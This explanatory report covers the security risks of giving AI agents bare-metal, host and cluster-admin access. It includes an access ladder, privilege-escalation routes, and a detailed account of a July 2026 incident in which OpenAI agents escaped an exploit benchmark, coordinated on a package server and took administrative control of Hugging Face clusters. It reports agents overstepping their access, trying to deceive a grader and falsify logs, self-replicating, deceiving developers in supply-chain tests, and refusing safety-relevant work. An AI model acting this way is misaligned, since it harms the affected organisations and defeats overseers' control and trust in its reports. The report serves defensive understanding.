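# AI systems with bare-metal and cluster access: the security risks and how access is governed

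## What bare-metal and cluster access means

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, that carries out a task over many steps. Agents now write the code that sets up servers, run experiments on large groups of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) and help audit the machines they run on. This work requires some control over those machines, which can range from running code in a sandbox (any environment meant to confine that code) to holding the same powers as the engineers who run the data centre.

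Bare metal is a physical server on which the customer's operating system runs directly on the hardware, without a hypervisor. A hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines on one physical server and keeps them apart. A cluster is a group of servers under common management, and each server in it, physical or virtual, is called a host or node. The root account has full control of one machine's operating system. The term "root access" is incomplete unless the machine is specified, because root in a virtual machine controls only that simulated computer, whereas root on a physical server normally controls every virtual machine on it.

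### Why AI work runs on bare metal

The usual reason for using bare metal is speed. CoreWeave, which rents out GPU servers, argues in *What Is Bare Metal?* that a hypervisor adds delay, that customers on a shared machine compete for its processors and memory, and that none of them can adjust the hardware's low-level settings. Training a large model spreads one job over many GPUs that exchange data constantly, so small delays add up. But CoreWeave sells bare-metal access and gives no measurements, and it claims lower delay in its comparison only "often" and "when implemented well".

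The other reason to use bare metal is privacy from other tenants, the customers who share a cloud's machines or networks. A bare-metal server has only one tenant, so no other customer's virtual machine runs on it, and CoreWeave counts this as a security benefit. The large AI laboratories seem to agree. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), a review of specialised GPU clouds, reports that these laboratories take bare-metal clusters and generally allow the cloud's operator only read-only access.

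This access gives the customer more responsibility for security. In Cisco's *Navigating Neocloud Solution Brief* (2026), the provider looks after the building, the hardware and the network, while the customer must secure the operating system, the GPU drivers, the data and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Cisco sells security products to these customers, but Nanos and colleagues, who tested 25 providers, describe much the same arrangement, in which most providers hand over dedicated servers with root access. If an engineer starts an agent under an administrator's account on such a server, the agent may therefore control the physical host from its first command.

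People probably give agents infrastructure work because there is a lot of it and it consists largely of text (commands, configuration files, logs), which agents already handle when they write software. *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024), from the US standards institute NIST, describes clusters ranging from a few nodes to tens of thousands. CoreWeave acknowledges that bare metal leaves its customers with more decisions about configuration and tuning. An agent that runs experiments also needs permission to start jobs, and when a job fails because of a faulty driver on the host, someone will be tempted to let the agent repair the driver too. Nanos and colleagues used the latest models in their audit of rented clusters.

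### Down through one server

The top layer is the application, such as a training script. Whoever controls it can read the data and passwords the script uses, change its results, and leave things out of its log.

The application often runs in a container, an isolated group of processes that shares the kernel, or core, of its host's operating system. According to the *Kubernetes Hardening Guide* (2022), by the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, many container services run applications as root by default, and an intruder in the container can create files, download scripts and alter the application. This access is still limited to the container. The host's kernel handles every process in the container, so an intruder can deceive tools inside it much more easily than a monitor on the host.

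Many clouds run containers inside a virtual machine with its own kernel. Someone with root on that machine can read every container inside it, change the kernel, and feed false reports to any monitoring software there, but cannot reach the hypervisor, which can still pause or delete the machine. Bare metal has no virtual machine layer. On several providers' systems, Nanos and colleagues escaped from a container and got root on the virtual machine beneath it, but did not try to break out of that machine. Without the virtual machine, the same escape would have reached the physical host.

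Anyone with root access to the physical host can read the memory and disks of nearly everything the server runs, replace any program, and edit the logs stored there. The risk of edited logs is a good reason to collect logs outside the cluster, as NSA and CISA recommend.

Firmware is software built into the hardware, below the operating system, and some of it runs before the operating system starts. A server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on its board that lets administrators power, reinstall and monitor the server remotely. The BMC works even when the server is shut down (CISA, 2023). According to NSA (2023), attackers who abuse a BMC can disable the protections that check a server's software at start-up and manipulate data on any attached disk. Neal Ziring, technical director of NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, warned of remote control "while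 bypassing traditional security tools". Those tools mostly run inside the operating system and cannot reliably detect what happens beneath it. Many GPU servers also have a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. Nanos and colleagues point out that reinstalling the host does not change the DPU's software.

### Across to the network and the control plane

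Servers in a GPU cluster usually sit on two networks. The frontend network connects them to the internet, and the backend network carries traffic between the servers. Whoever controls the switches can read unencrypted traffic, redirect it or cut it off, and this may leave no trace in a server's own logs.

Storage is also connected to these networks. NIST explains that in most high-performance file systems, each node's operating system enforces the rules on who may read which file. A rogue machine that attaches the file system therefore has complete control of all the data in it, whoever owns the files.

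The control plane is the set of services that control what runs where in a cluster and who may change it. Two common systems for this are Slurm, which schedules computing jobs, and Kubernetes, which deploys, scales and manages applications in containers. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes a design in which users send requests to a central server, a data store holds the state of the cluster, and a scheduler picks a node for each new pod (one or more containers that Kubernetes handles as a unit). A small program on each node makes sure the containers assigned to it are running. In clouds, another component calls the provider's interface, for example to set up routes between machines.

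A person who controls these services can use the control plane to read the stored passwords and keys of every application, change the software that runs on any node, and stop anything that is running, all without logging in to a server. They can also hide much of what they do. Kubernetes keeps no audit log until an administrator enables one. Even then, Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that a permission on the nodes' own interface lets its holder run commands in every pod on a node without an entry in the audit log. In scientific clusters, the equivalent target is what NIST calls the management zone. Its servers store both the software images for the nodes and the logs of the entire system, so an intruder there could change what the machines run and then alter the logs to hide it.

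### A ladder of access

Six levels of access cover most cases:

1. Code in a sandbox: the agent's own processes, plus whatever files, keys and network connections the sandbox allows.
2. Root in a virtual machine: everything inside one simulated computer, including its containers.
3. Root on a physical host: every container and virtual machine on one server.
4. Control of firmware or the BMC: the layer beneath one server's operating system, where changes can survive a reinstallation.
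5. Cluster-admin: permission to change anything in a Kubernetes cluster.
6. Control of the cloud account: power to create, alter or delete servers, networks and storage, in every cluster that belongs to the account.

The numbering is only roughly an order of power, because levels 1 to 4 go deeper into a single machine, while cluster-admin and the cloud account reach across many. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* defines cluster-admin as permission to take any action on any resource in all namespaces, the compartments into which administrators divide a cluster. This includes starting privileged pods, which run with much of the host's own power and can give the user access to the node beneath. Someone with cluster-admin can therefore often obtain root on one host after another without touching firmware. (If the nodes are virtual machines, this gives root only in the virtual machines.)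 Access to a single BMC gives deeper control of one server but, by itself, no control over the others.

Root on one host can also amount to cluster-admin, depending on how the cluster is set up. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied popular Kubernetes platforms and found that in half of them any container escape had been enough to take over the whole cluster, because every node held credentials equivalent to an administrator's. Palo Alto Networks reports that 62.5% of the platforms had put privileged credentials on every node. The platforms have since fixed the built-in problem, but Unit 42 cautions that add-ons from other suppliers might bring it back.

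### Granted, inherited or taken

Somebody may give an agent any of these levels of access for a task. The rule for such grants is least privilege, meaning that a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. The Kubernetes documentation also applies this rule to human administrators, advising them to use cluster-admin accounts only where specifically needed. But Kubernetes has no way to require two people to approve a change, so, as NSA and CISA observe, at least one administrative account must be able to take control of the cluster.

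Permissions also tend to grant more access than their names suggest. Permission to start workloads in a namespace implicitly lets a user reach the passwords and keys stored there and act with the rights of any service account (an identity for a program rather than a person) in it. An engineer who lets an agent "just submit jobs" also grants it this access, perhaps without knowing it.

An agent can also inherit access by using a credential that nobody gave it for the task but that it can reach, such as a key in a configuration file or an engineer's saved login. For example, Kubernetes by default places a service account's token, a kind of digital pass, in every pod, whether or not the application needs it. NSA and CISA warn that intruders can collect these tokens and use them to go further into the cluster. The danger depends on what the token gives access to. Kubernetes' default rules give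 service accounts outside the system's own namespace almost no rights. The risk grows when an administrator attaches a powerful role to the account, which is tempting because, according to the Kubernetes documentation, broad grants are easier to administer. Cisco similarly warns that one over-privileged credential in a GPU cloud can be enough to take over an entire fleet.

Finally, an agent can gain access by exploiting a flaw, for example in the container runtime, the program that starts and manages containers on each node. This means a barrier has failed, whereas an agent can be granted access or inherit a key without any such failure. Kubernetes (2021), a commentary on an earlier edition of the NSA and CISA guide, describes the worst outcome as a container running as root that escapes to the host as root. An attacker then has complete control of that node and a way to reach others.

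Real incidents combine these routes. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, AI agents exploited a flaw in a data service and collected the credentials they found there. Nanos and colleagues report that the agents had cluster-admin rights on several clusters within days. Distinguishing the routes is still useful because the remedies differ. A software update does not secure a key left in a readable file, and an agent that uses such a key may not trigger an alarm, since the system treats the request as authorised.

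### A four-node example

Suppose a small company rents four bare-metal servers with eight GPUs each. The servers share one file system and run Kubernetes, with its control plane on a separate machine. The company asks an agent to speed up a training script and gives it a container with one GPU on the first server. Other people's jobs are using the remaining 31 GPUs.

| Level of access | GPUs within reach | What else the agent reaches |
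|---|---|---|
| Code in a sandbox | 1 | The script, its data and any token in the container; other pods over the network, unless an administrator has set rules against it |
| Root in a virtual machine | Does not arise | These servers run no virtual machines |
| Root on a physical host | 8 | Every container on the first server, that node's credentials, and possibly all files on the shared file system |
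| Firmware or BMC | 8 | The same server even while it is shut down, with changes that may outlast a reinstallation |
| Cluster-admin | 32 | Every stored password and key in the cluster and, through privileged pods, root on all four hosts |
| Cloud account | 32, plus any the account can rent | Backups, networks and other clusters in the account, and the power to delete them |

Root on one host gives access to a quarter of the GPUs but perhaps all of the company's files, because the node's operating system enforces the access rules on the shared file system. Cluster-admin gives access to every GPU but not to the four baseboard management controllers (BMCs), as long as the cloud provider has kept its customers off the management network. Nanos and colleagues found providers that had not done this.

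The agent may also be able to see servers beyond the company's four. On one rented cluster, the same testers had four nodes of their own but could find 80 on the backend network, because the provider had misconfigured its partitions.

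## What an AI system could do with that access

An agent that can list 80 servers on a network may go on to do damage, depending partly on whether anyone wants it to. Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which outsiders used its Claude models for attacks, and argues that AI lets such people work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. A person can also hijack somebody else's agent by hiding instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read (a prompt injection). Even with no attacker involved, an agent can exceed its instructions, usually while pursuing the task its user set.

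A developer can close a malicious user's account, but the user may then move to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that Anthropic has seen attackers do this. A model that resists prompt injection is harder to hijack, and OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resists it significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither measure stops an agent that oversteps inside its own developer's laboratory. Limiting permissions helps in all three cases, because a credential opens the same files whoever is behind the request.

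### Copying model weights

To copy a model's weights, an agent has to find the files, read them and send them out of the cluster. Being able to run code in a sandbox is enough if someone has put the weights there, for instance so that the agent can fine-tune the model. Otherwise the agent needs root on a host that stores or runs the model, or cluster-admin, which usually lets it reach such a host. How long the copying takes depends on the size of the files and the speed of the outbound connection.

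Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, tested whether models could break into deliberately vulnerable machines, transfer the files that a model needs and start that model on the new machine. Anthropic's Claude Opus models succeeded more than 80% of the time in some scenarios, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. But they were installing Qwen, an open-weight model whose files nobody was guarding. The experiment shows that current models can transfer and install a model, but it is much weaker evidence that they could get a company's secret weights past its defences.

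### Running unrecorded workloads and copies of itself

An agent with permission to submit jobs can run work that nobody asked for, but the scheduler normally records the job and its owner. To avoid that record, the agent needs either root on a host, where it can start a process outside the scheduler, or administrative access to the control plane. With access to the cloud account, it could rent extra machines, although these would appear on the bill.

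To copy itself, an open-weight model has to move its weights to another machine with enough memory to run them. An agent built on a closed model such as Claude normally has no access to its own weights, but it can still start more agents that call the developer's servers with a stolen key. The developer can stop all of them by cancelling the key, but has to notice them first. Nanos and colleagues recount that OpenAI's agents used an internal package server as a message board for about seven weeks before the company noticed.

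The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes self-replication among the risks it evaluates. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, described early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI said these signs appeared only in tightly controlled experiments and that no model showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

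Later replication tests have gone further, but still under artificial conditions. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reports a success rate of roughly 37% for a full attack by an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine. In one of the experiments Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, it ran a small Google model across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the separate tasks but could not reliably complete the whole process. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and stronger models did complete it, in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security measures.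 Anthropic did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, the case most relevant to GPU clusters.

### Altering training runs, evaluations and logs

An AI agent needs very little access to tamper with training or evaluations. If it edits a training script, it can change what the model learns, and if it runs an evaluation, it can change the score it records. Hiding the change is harder, because the agent would need root access on the host or control of the management servers to edit the logs, and neither would let it alter copies of the logs that the operator keeps elsewhere.

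Coding agents routinely edit scripts and results, so the main doubt is whether an agent would do this against its users' wishes. AISI tested four frontier models in the role of coding assistants at an AI laboratory. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports no confirmed research sabotage, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to work on safety-relevant tasks. Such refusals can delay research, but researchers can see when they happen.

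These models are older than the ones in the incidents of summer 2026, and the newer evidence is less reassuring. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face intrusion also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. A falsified score could matter well beyond one test, because developers use evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release. Reading a model's reasoning may not expose the problem. OpenAI writes that auditors need techniques beyond examining the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model produces before it acts.

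### Spreading to other systems

To spread, an agent needs a network route to another machine and either a credential or a flaw that lets it in. Root access on one host often gives it more credentials. An agent with cluster-admin access doesn't need an attack to spread within the cluster, because it can start its own workloads on every node.

AISI measures this ability in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent works towards a set goal without human help. The table shows AISI's main results for 2026.

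| Range | What the agent faces | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network with four subnets and about 20 hosts; roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts for an earlier version, 6 of 10 for a later one; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A seven-step attack on an industrial control system | Later version of Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
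| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security and no planted route to the goal | GPT-5.6 Sol: none; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes the design of The Last Ones, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports the earlier Mythos result. When AISI published the later Mythos and GPT-5.5 results in May, it cautioned that they did not show how models would perform against defended company systems (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026).

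The Zero Energy range, whose results AISI published on 1 December, partly addresses that objection. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and keeps its corporate, management and research systems in separate Windows domains. Its protections include endpoint security software and a dedicated workstation for administrators, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The agents began with network access but no login, and had to obtain an administrator's credential for the research domain. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

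AISI attached many caveats to the result. It had disabled the models' safeguards, switched off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and used software updates from before September 2026. No human or automated security team was responding to the attack. A configuration mistake also let the agents reach internal services without first breaking into the machines at the network's edge. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise". Starting from that position weakens the result as evidence about attacks from outside, but it matters much less for an agent that works inside a company's cluster, because such an agent already starts there.

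A more serious limitation is that the test had no defenders. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The two statements are compatible because AISI is describing what the models can do, while Haigh is describing what a defended network can withstand. The test also used a Windows network, whereas GPU clusters usually run Linux. The result is still worrying for weight theft, because an administrator of a research domain can normally read the research.

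The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large improvements on easy, medium and hard challenges, but no solutions in the top category, "Elite". AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, and Haigh expects them to reach roughly Astra's level during 2027. An attacker could then use a model of that level without needing OpenAI's permission or having to get round its safeguards.

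An agent can also spread without root access to any machine. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker gets malicious code into software that users then install themselves. The attacker needs little more than an internet connection and an account for submitting code. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested the model in a simulated supply-chain attack, with the classifiers that normally block hacking switched off. The simulation had no internet connection, and AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*.

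Software on the simulated internet was outside the scope of the test, but GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on it in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. AISI then tightened the instructions to limit the test to named local systems, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

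In OpenAI's own testing, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks, but its comparison is fair. OpenAI and AISI tested different situations, so both results may be accurate. If they are, good behaviour in one situation is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its test, meaning that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that its environment was simulated. AISI still thinks the model could attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

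### Destroying data and halting services

Destruction probably takes the least skill of all these harms. Root access on one host is enough to erase that host's disks and stop its jobs, and cluster-admin access extends this to every workload in the cluster. Access to the cloud account is the most dangerous level for this harm, because it may also let the AI system delete the backups.

An agent can do such damage by accident, with valid permissions and a bad command. It can also overload a system. Nanos and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents used the package server so heavily that it broke down on 4 July, which is how the company discovered the agents' messages. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. But OpenAI is comparing two of its own products, and an improvement in the average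 does not help much if one rare mistake can delete a cluster.

A person directing an agent can aim for maximum damage. In late November 2026 an AI-assisted attack disrupted the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and many of its online benefit systems were still unavailable on the fifth day. The government had not yet said who was responsible, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The outage shows how much a halted service can harm the public, but it does not show that an agent acted on its own. Outages can also be wrongly blamed on AI. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that a US cabinet member passed on speculation that superintelligence had caused several American outages that month. Investigators and the companies traced them to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network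 capacity.

### Amodei's botnet forecast

Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reported on an essay of 12 September 2026 in which Amodei discussed a more capable version of the swarm of agents that had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months agents like these might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices controlled by a remote operator.

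The forecast assumes that capabilities will keep rising quickly. Zero Energy supports this, with the qualification about defenders. The forecast also assumes that stronger agents will be about as misaligned (as prone to pursue aims their developers did not intend) as those in the Hugging Face case. This second assumption is harder to judge. OpenAI claims that its newer model is better behaved, but AISI's supply-chain result suggests that the problem persists, at least with safeguards off. Sabin points out that the Hugging Face agents were also running without their safety classifiers, in a hacking test.

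Most of the critics concentrate on computing power. An ordinary botnet runs on its victims' devices at almost no cost, but an AI swarm needs enough computing power to run its models. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that this is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", because providers can cut off commercial models and attackers who use open ones have to pay for hardware. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argues in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that agents would need human help to get much more computing power because advanced chips are in short supply.

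Anthropic tried to answer this objection with its October experiments. If hijacked devices can run the model between them, nobody has to pay for the hardware. The answer is only partly convincing. On weak devices, parts of the replication process could take days, and the company's date for autonomous replication by small models, the end of 2026, is extrapolated from past improvement. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an interesting technical paper but saw more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in it, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026). With cluster access, a swarm that had root on a few hundred GPU servers could run much larger models than one made of television boxes. Anthropic raises the possibility that future systems will target data-centre processors, but it has not demonstrated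 this step.

The words "entire internet" are the weakest part of the forecast. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told CBS News that the internet has no central switch and no single operating system to compromise. Even very successful botnets have reached only a small part of it. DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026) describes a March 2026 operation by US, German and Canadian authorities against four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices. But a swarm could do enormous harm without taking over the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that compromising a few widely used software providers would be enough for a global effect. It therefore seems reasonable to worry about a large botnet that is difficult to remove on Amodei's timescale, but nothing published so far comes close to supporting the forecast of a literal takeover.

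### What the vulnerability statistics show

Public records don't clearly show that AI has transformed the search for software flaws. Nanos and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, counted CVEs, the numbered entries in a public catalogue of known flaws, for software that GPU clusters depend on, including Nvidia's GPU driver, Kubernetes and Docker. They expected an increase, but in the vast majority of the statistics they examined, they could not reject the hypothesis of no change. The results for the Linux kernel were mixed. August 2026 was on course for a record number of CVEs, but June, perhaps the height of public discussion of AI hacking, was close to the long-run median.

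Nanos and colleagues did find an exception among the members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in widely used software with AI. After the project began, these organisations' CVE counts rose significantly compared with the year before and with a control group. The researchers are wary of this result because members have a reason to advertise how many bugs they fix, and because the team had run many other tests that found no significant effect, so one was likely to come out significant by chance. CVEs in Nvidia's and AMD's AI software also rose, but the researchers think heavier use and more frequent code changes explain this better than AI bug-hunting does.

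This is a useful check on claims, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, that AI has already overturned computer security, but it is a poor test of Amodei's forecast. CVEs record flaws that people have found and disclosed, and do not directly measure how many attacks succeed. Publication may also lag behind discovery, as Nanos and colleagues acknowledge, because human reviewers have more reports than they can handle. Most importantly, an agent inside a badly configured cluster may not need a new flaw. In their audit, Nanos and colleagues used published vulnerabilities and providers' configuration mistakes to run code across the boundary between two customer accounts that they controlled, and added no CVEs to the catalogue.

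## Cases in which AI agents gained root or cluster control

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents used a mixture of new flaws and ordinary configuration mistakes to break into systems at Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself. The first agents escaped an environment where OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and took administrative control of part of Hugging Face's production systems. A week later, other agents gained the same kind of control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

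This is probably the best documented case of its kind. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and published a detailed timeline on 27 July. OpenAI released a technical report in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same month, gives an outside account of what the agents did and why. Hugging Face and OpenAI disagree on some points, including how many clusters the agents controlled.

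### Out of the sandbox

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI switched off the models' safety classifiers to measure their full ability. Each agent worked in a container with no direct internet access. It got software from an internal package server, which fetched programs from the internet and kept copies.

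The package server repeatedly failed as a barrier. In May, during training, agents that could not obtain files they needed for their tasks began leaving notes for one another on the server. On 26 May, agents used a flaw in it to reach the internet, and on 26 June they used another to gain administrator control of it. OpenAI describes this as control of the service and does not report root access to the underlying machine, so this step's exact place on the ladder of access is unclear. It still mattered because many research containers depended on the server. OpenAI rebuilt the server after the breakdown of 4 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt server.

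According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 9 July one agent obtained root in the virtual machine that hosted its container, and a second agent did the same later that night. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it reached the internet through the package server, which OpenAI had exempted from those controls to allow software downloads.

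The agents also needed a base outside OpenAI. They found a test application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online without a login, and they gained root inside that customer's container. Modal says its own isolation held, which is consistent with the agents entering through an application the customer had left open. Hugging Face's timeline lists the first root commands at 04:01 UTC on 9 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), but OpenAI records the first code execution at 08:30 and root at 11:34.

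### From one worker to the control plane

Hugging Face lets users upload datasets. Its servers open and process them in small containers called workers, which run inside a Kubernetes cluster. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents, giving the agents accounts they could use to upload datasets.

At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a dataset uploaded by an agent caused a worker to return some of its own local files, including credentials for the production environment. The check that restricts what an uploaded dataset may refer to had failed. The agents could read files but not yet run anything.

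At 16:07, an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face worker, because Hugging Face's software had treated part of a user's file as instructions. OpenAI eventually counted 41 workers on which its agents had run code. Each worker is a container and several can share a host, so there may have been fewer than 41 servers. This was still the lowest level of access, although it was on another company's production system.

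The agents gained root on a physical or virtual host that evening, at 19:53 according to noze, which worked from Hugging Face's timeline. They used permissions that the compromised worker already had in Kubernetes to enter a privileged container, and from there they controlled the host. This did not require a flaw in the container software. The barrier that failed was the cluster's own rules on what a worker may request and which containers may run with the host's powers. Hugging Face seems to have drawn the same conclusion, because its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists stricter controls on what its clusters admit among the repairs.

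Gaining access to the control plane was even simpler. According to noze, the agents used a stolen credential at 22:43 belonging to a shared connector, a program linking several clusters. Somebody had mistakenly given the connector's account full administrative rights, contrary to the principle of least privilege, so the agents needed no further attack. OpenAI places the theft shortly before midnight and says that the agent then listed about 54 destinations that the credential could reach.

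Early on 12 July, an agent started a privileged container with access to its host's files in a separate cluster that Hugging Face used as a sandbox. Another agent started a pod in a second connected cluster. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in one worker to having "administrative and host-level access across multiple Hugging Face clusters" in under 13 hours. Counting from the first command at 16:07, they had that access by about 05:00.

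The agents had also found a valid key that let machines join Hugging Face's internal network. noze reports that they joined it and reached 181 devices. On 13 July they downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered one repository and opened a draft change, which set off an automatic build, but nobody merged the change and it never reached production. Their cluster-admin rights and write access to source code would have let them do far more.

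The damage to customers was small by comparison. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. All five appeared to relate to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar benchmark. The agents already had enough access to delete or change a great deal, and the harm was limited mainly by their focus on one benchmark rather than by Hugging Face's security.

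The attack had also weakened greatly before Hugging Face shut it out. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the others. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, since so many agents are unlikely to have used up their budgets at once. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. It is unclear how much further the full group would have gone with another day.

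### How many clusters the agents controlled

Hugging Face's first disclosure reported node-level access and movement into "several internal clusters". Its later timeline, as summarized by noze, adds that the connector's credential gave cluster-admin rights on several of them.

OpenAI's report gives differing accounts of the access gained in the intrusion. Its summary lists administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and the privileged container in another, while a later passage describes administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters. Between these passages, OpenAI describes the access gained around midnight as "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access". That phrase is puzzling because an administrator can normally change things as well as list them.

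The most likely explanation is that the companies are counting different things. Hugging Face could check its own settings to see what the stolen credential permitted, while OpenAI could check its agents' records to see what they did with it. If so, the agents fully used administrative power in at least one cluster and held it, mostly unused, in several. The larger number is the better measure of risk, because a different agent with the same credential might have used all of that power.

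The number of nodes on which the agents had root is also unclear. OpenAI confirms root on "at least one production node". noze describes self-restarting processes that the agents spread across eleven nodes, but does not make clear whether the agents had root on all of them.

No outsider has answered either question. Hugging Face's timeline is the victim's own account, as noze points out, and Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI to exclude the extent of the security compromise from their investigation.

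### What the agents were after

Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures the capabilities of AI agents, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI gave the three about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the package server, which the agents had turned into a message board.

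OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it between 8 and 13 July. Around 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, including over 90% of the 533 agents that used the board and were active at the height of the attack.

The board substantially increased what the agents could do. One agent would find a way in, another would reproduce it and post the result, and hundreds could then use it. Some agents took on the job of assigning work to others. Some ran experiments to help the rest, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone.

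Wijk and colleagues disagree with Hugging Face's view, quoted by Schneier, that the agents attacked the company to steal the test solutions. OpenAI's report also describes agents looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly lacked information about how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. They hoped Hugging Face held records showing how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Many also studied ways to falsify the record of their own actions.

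Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such scorer. If so, the agents broke into another company to learn about a check that did not exist, and they could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flags.

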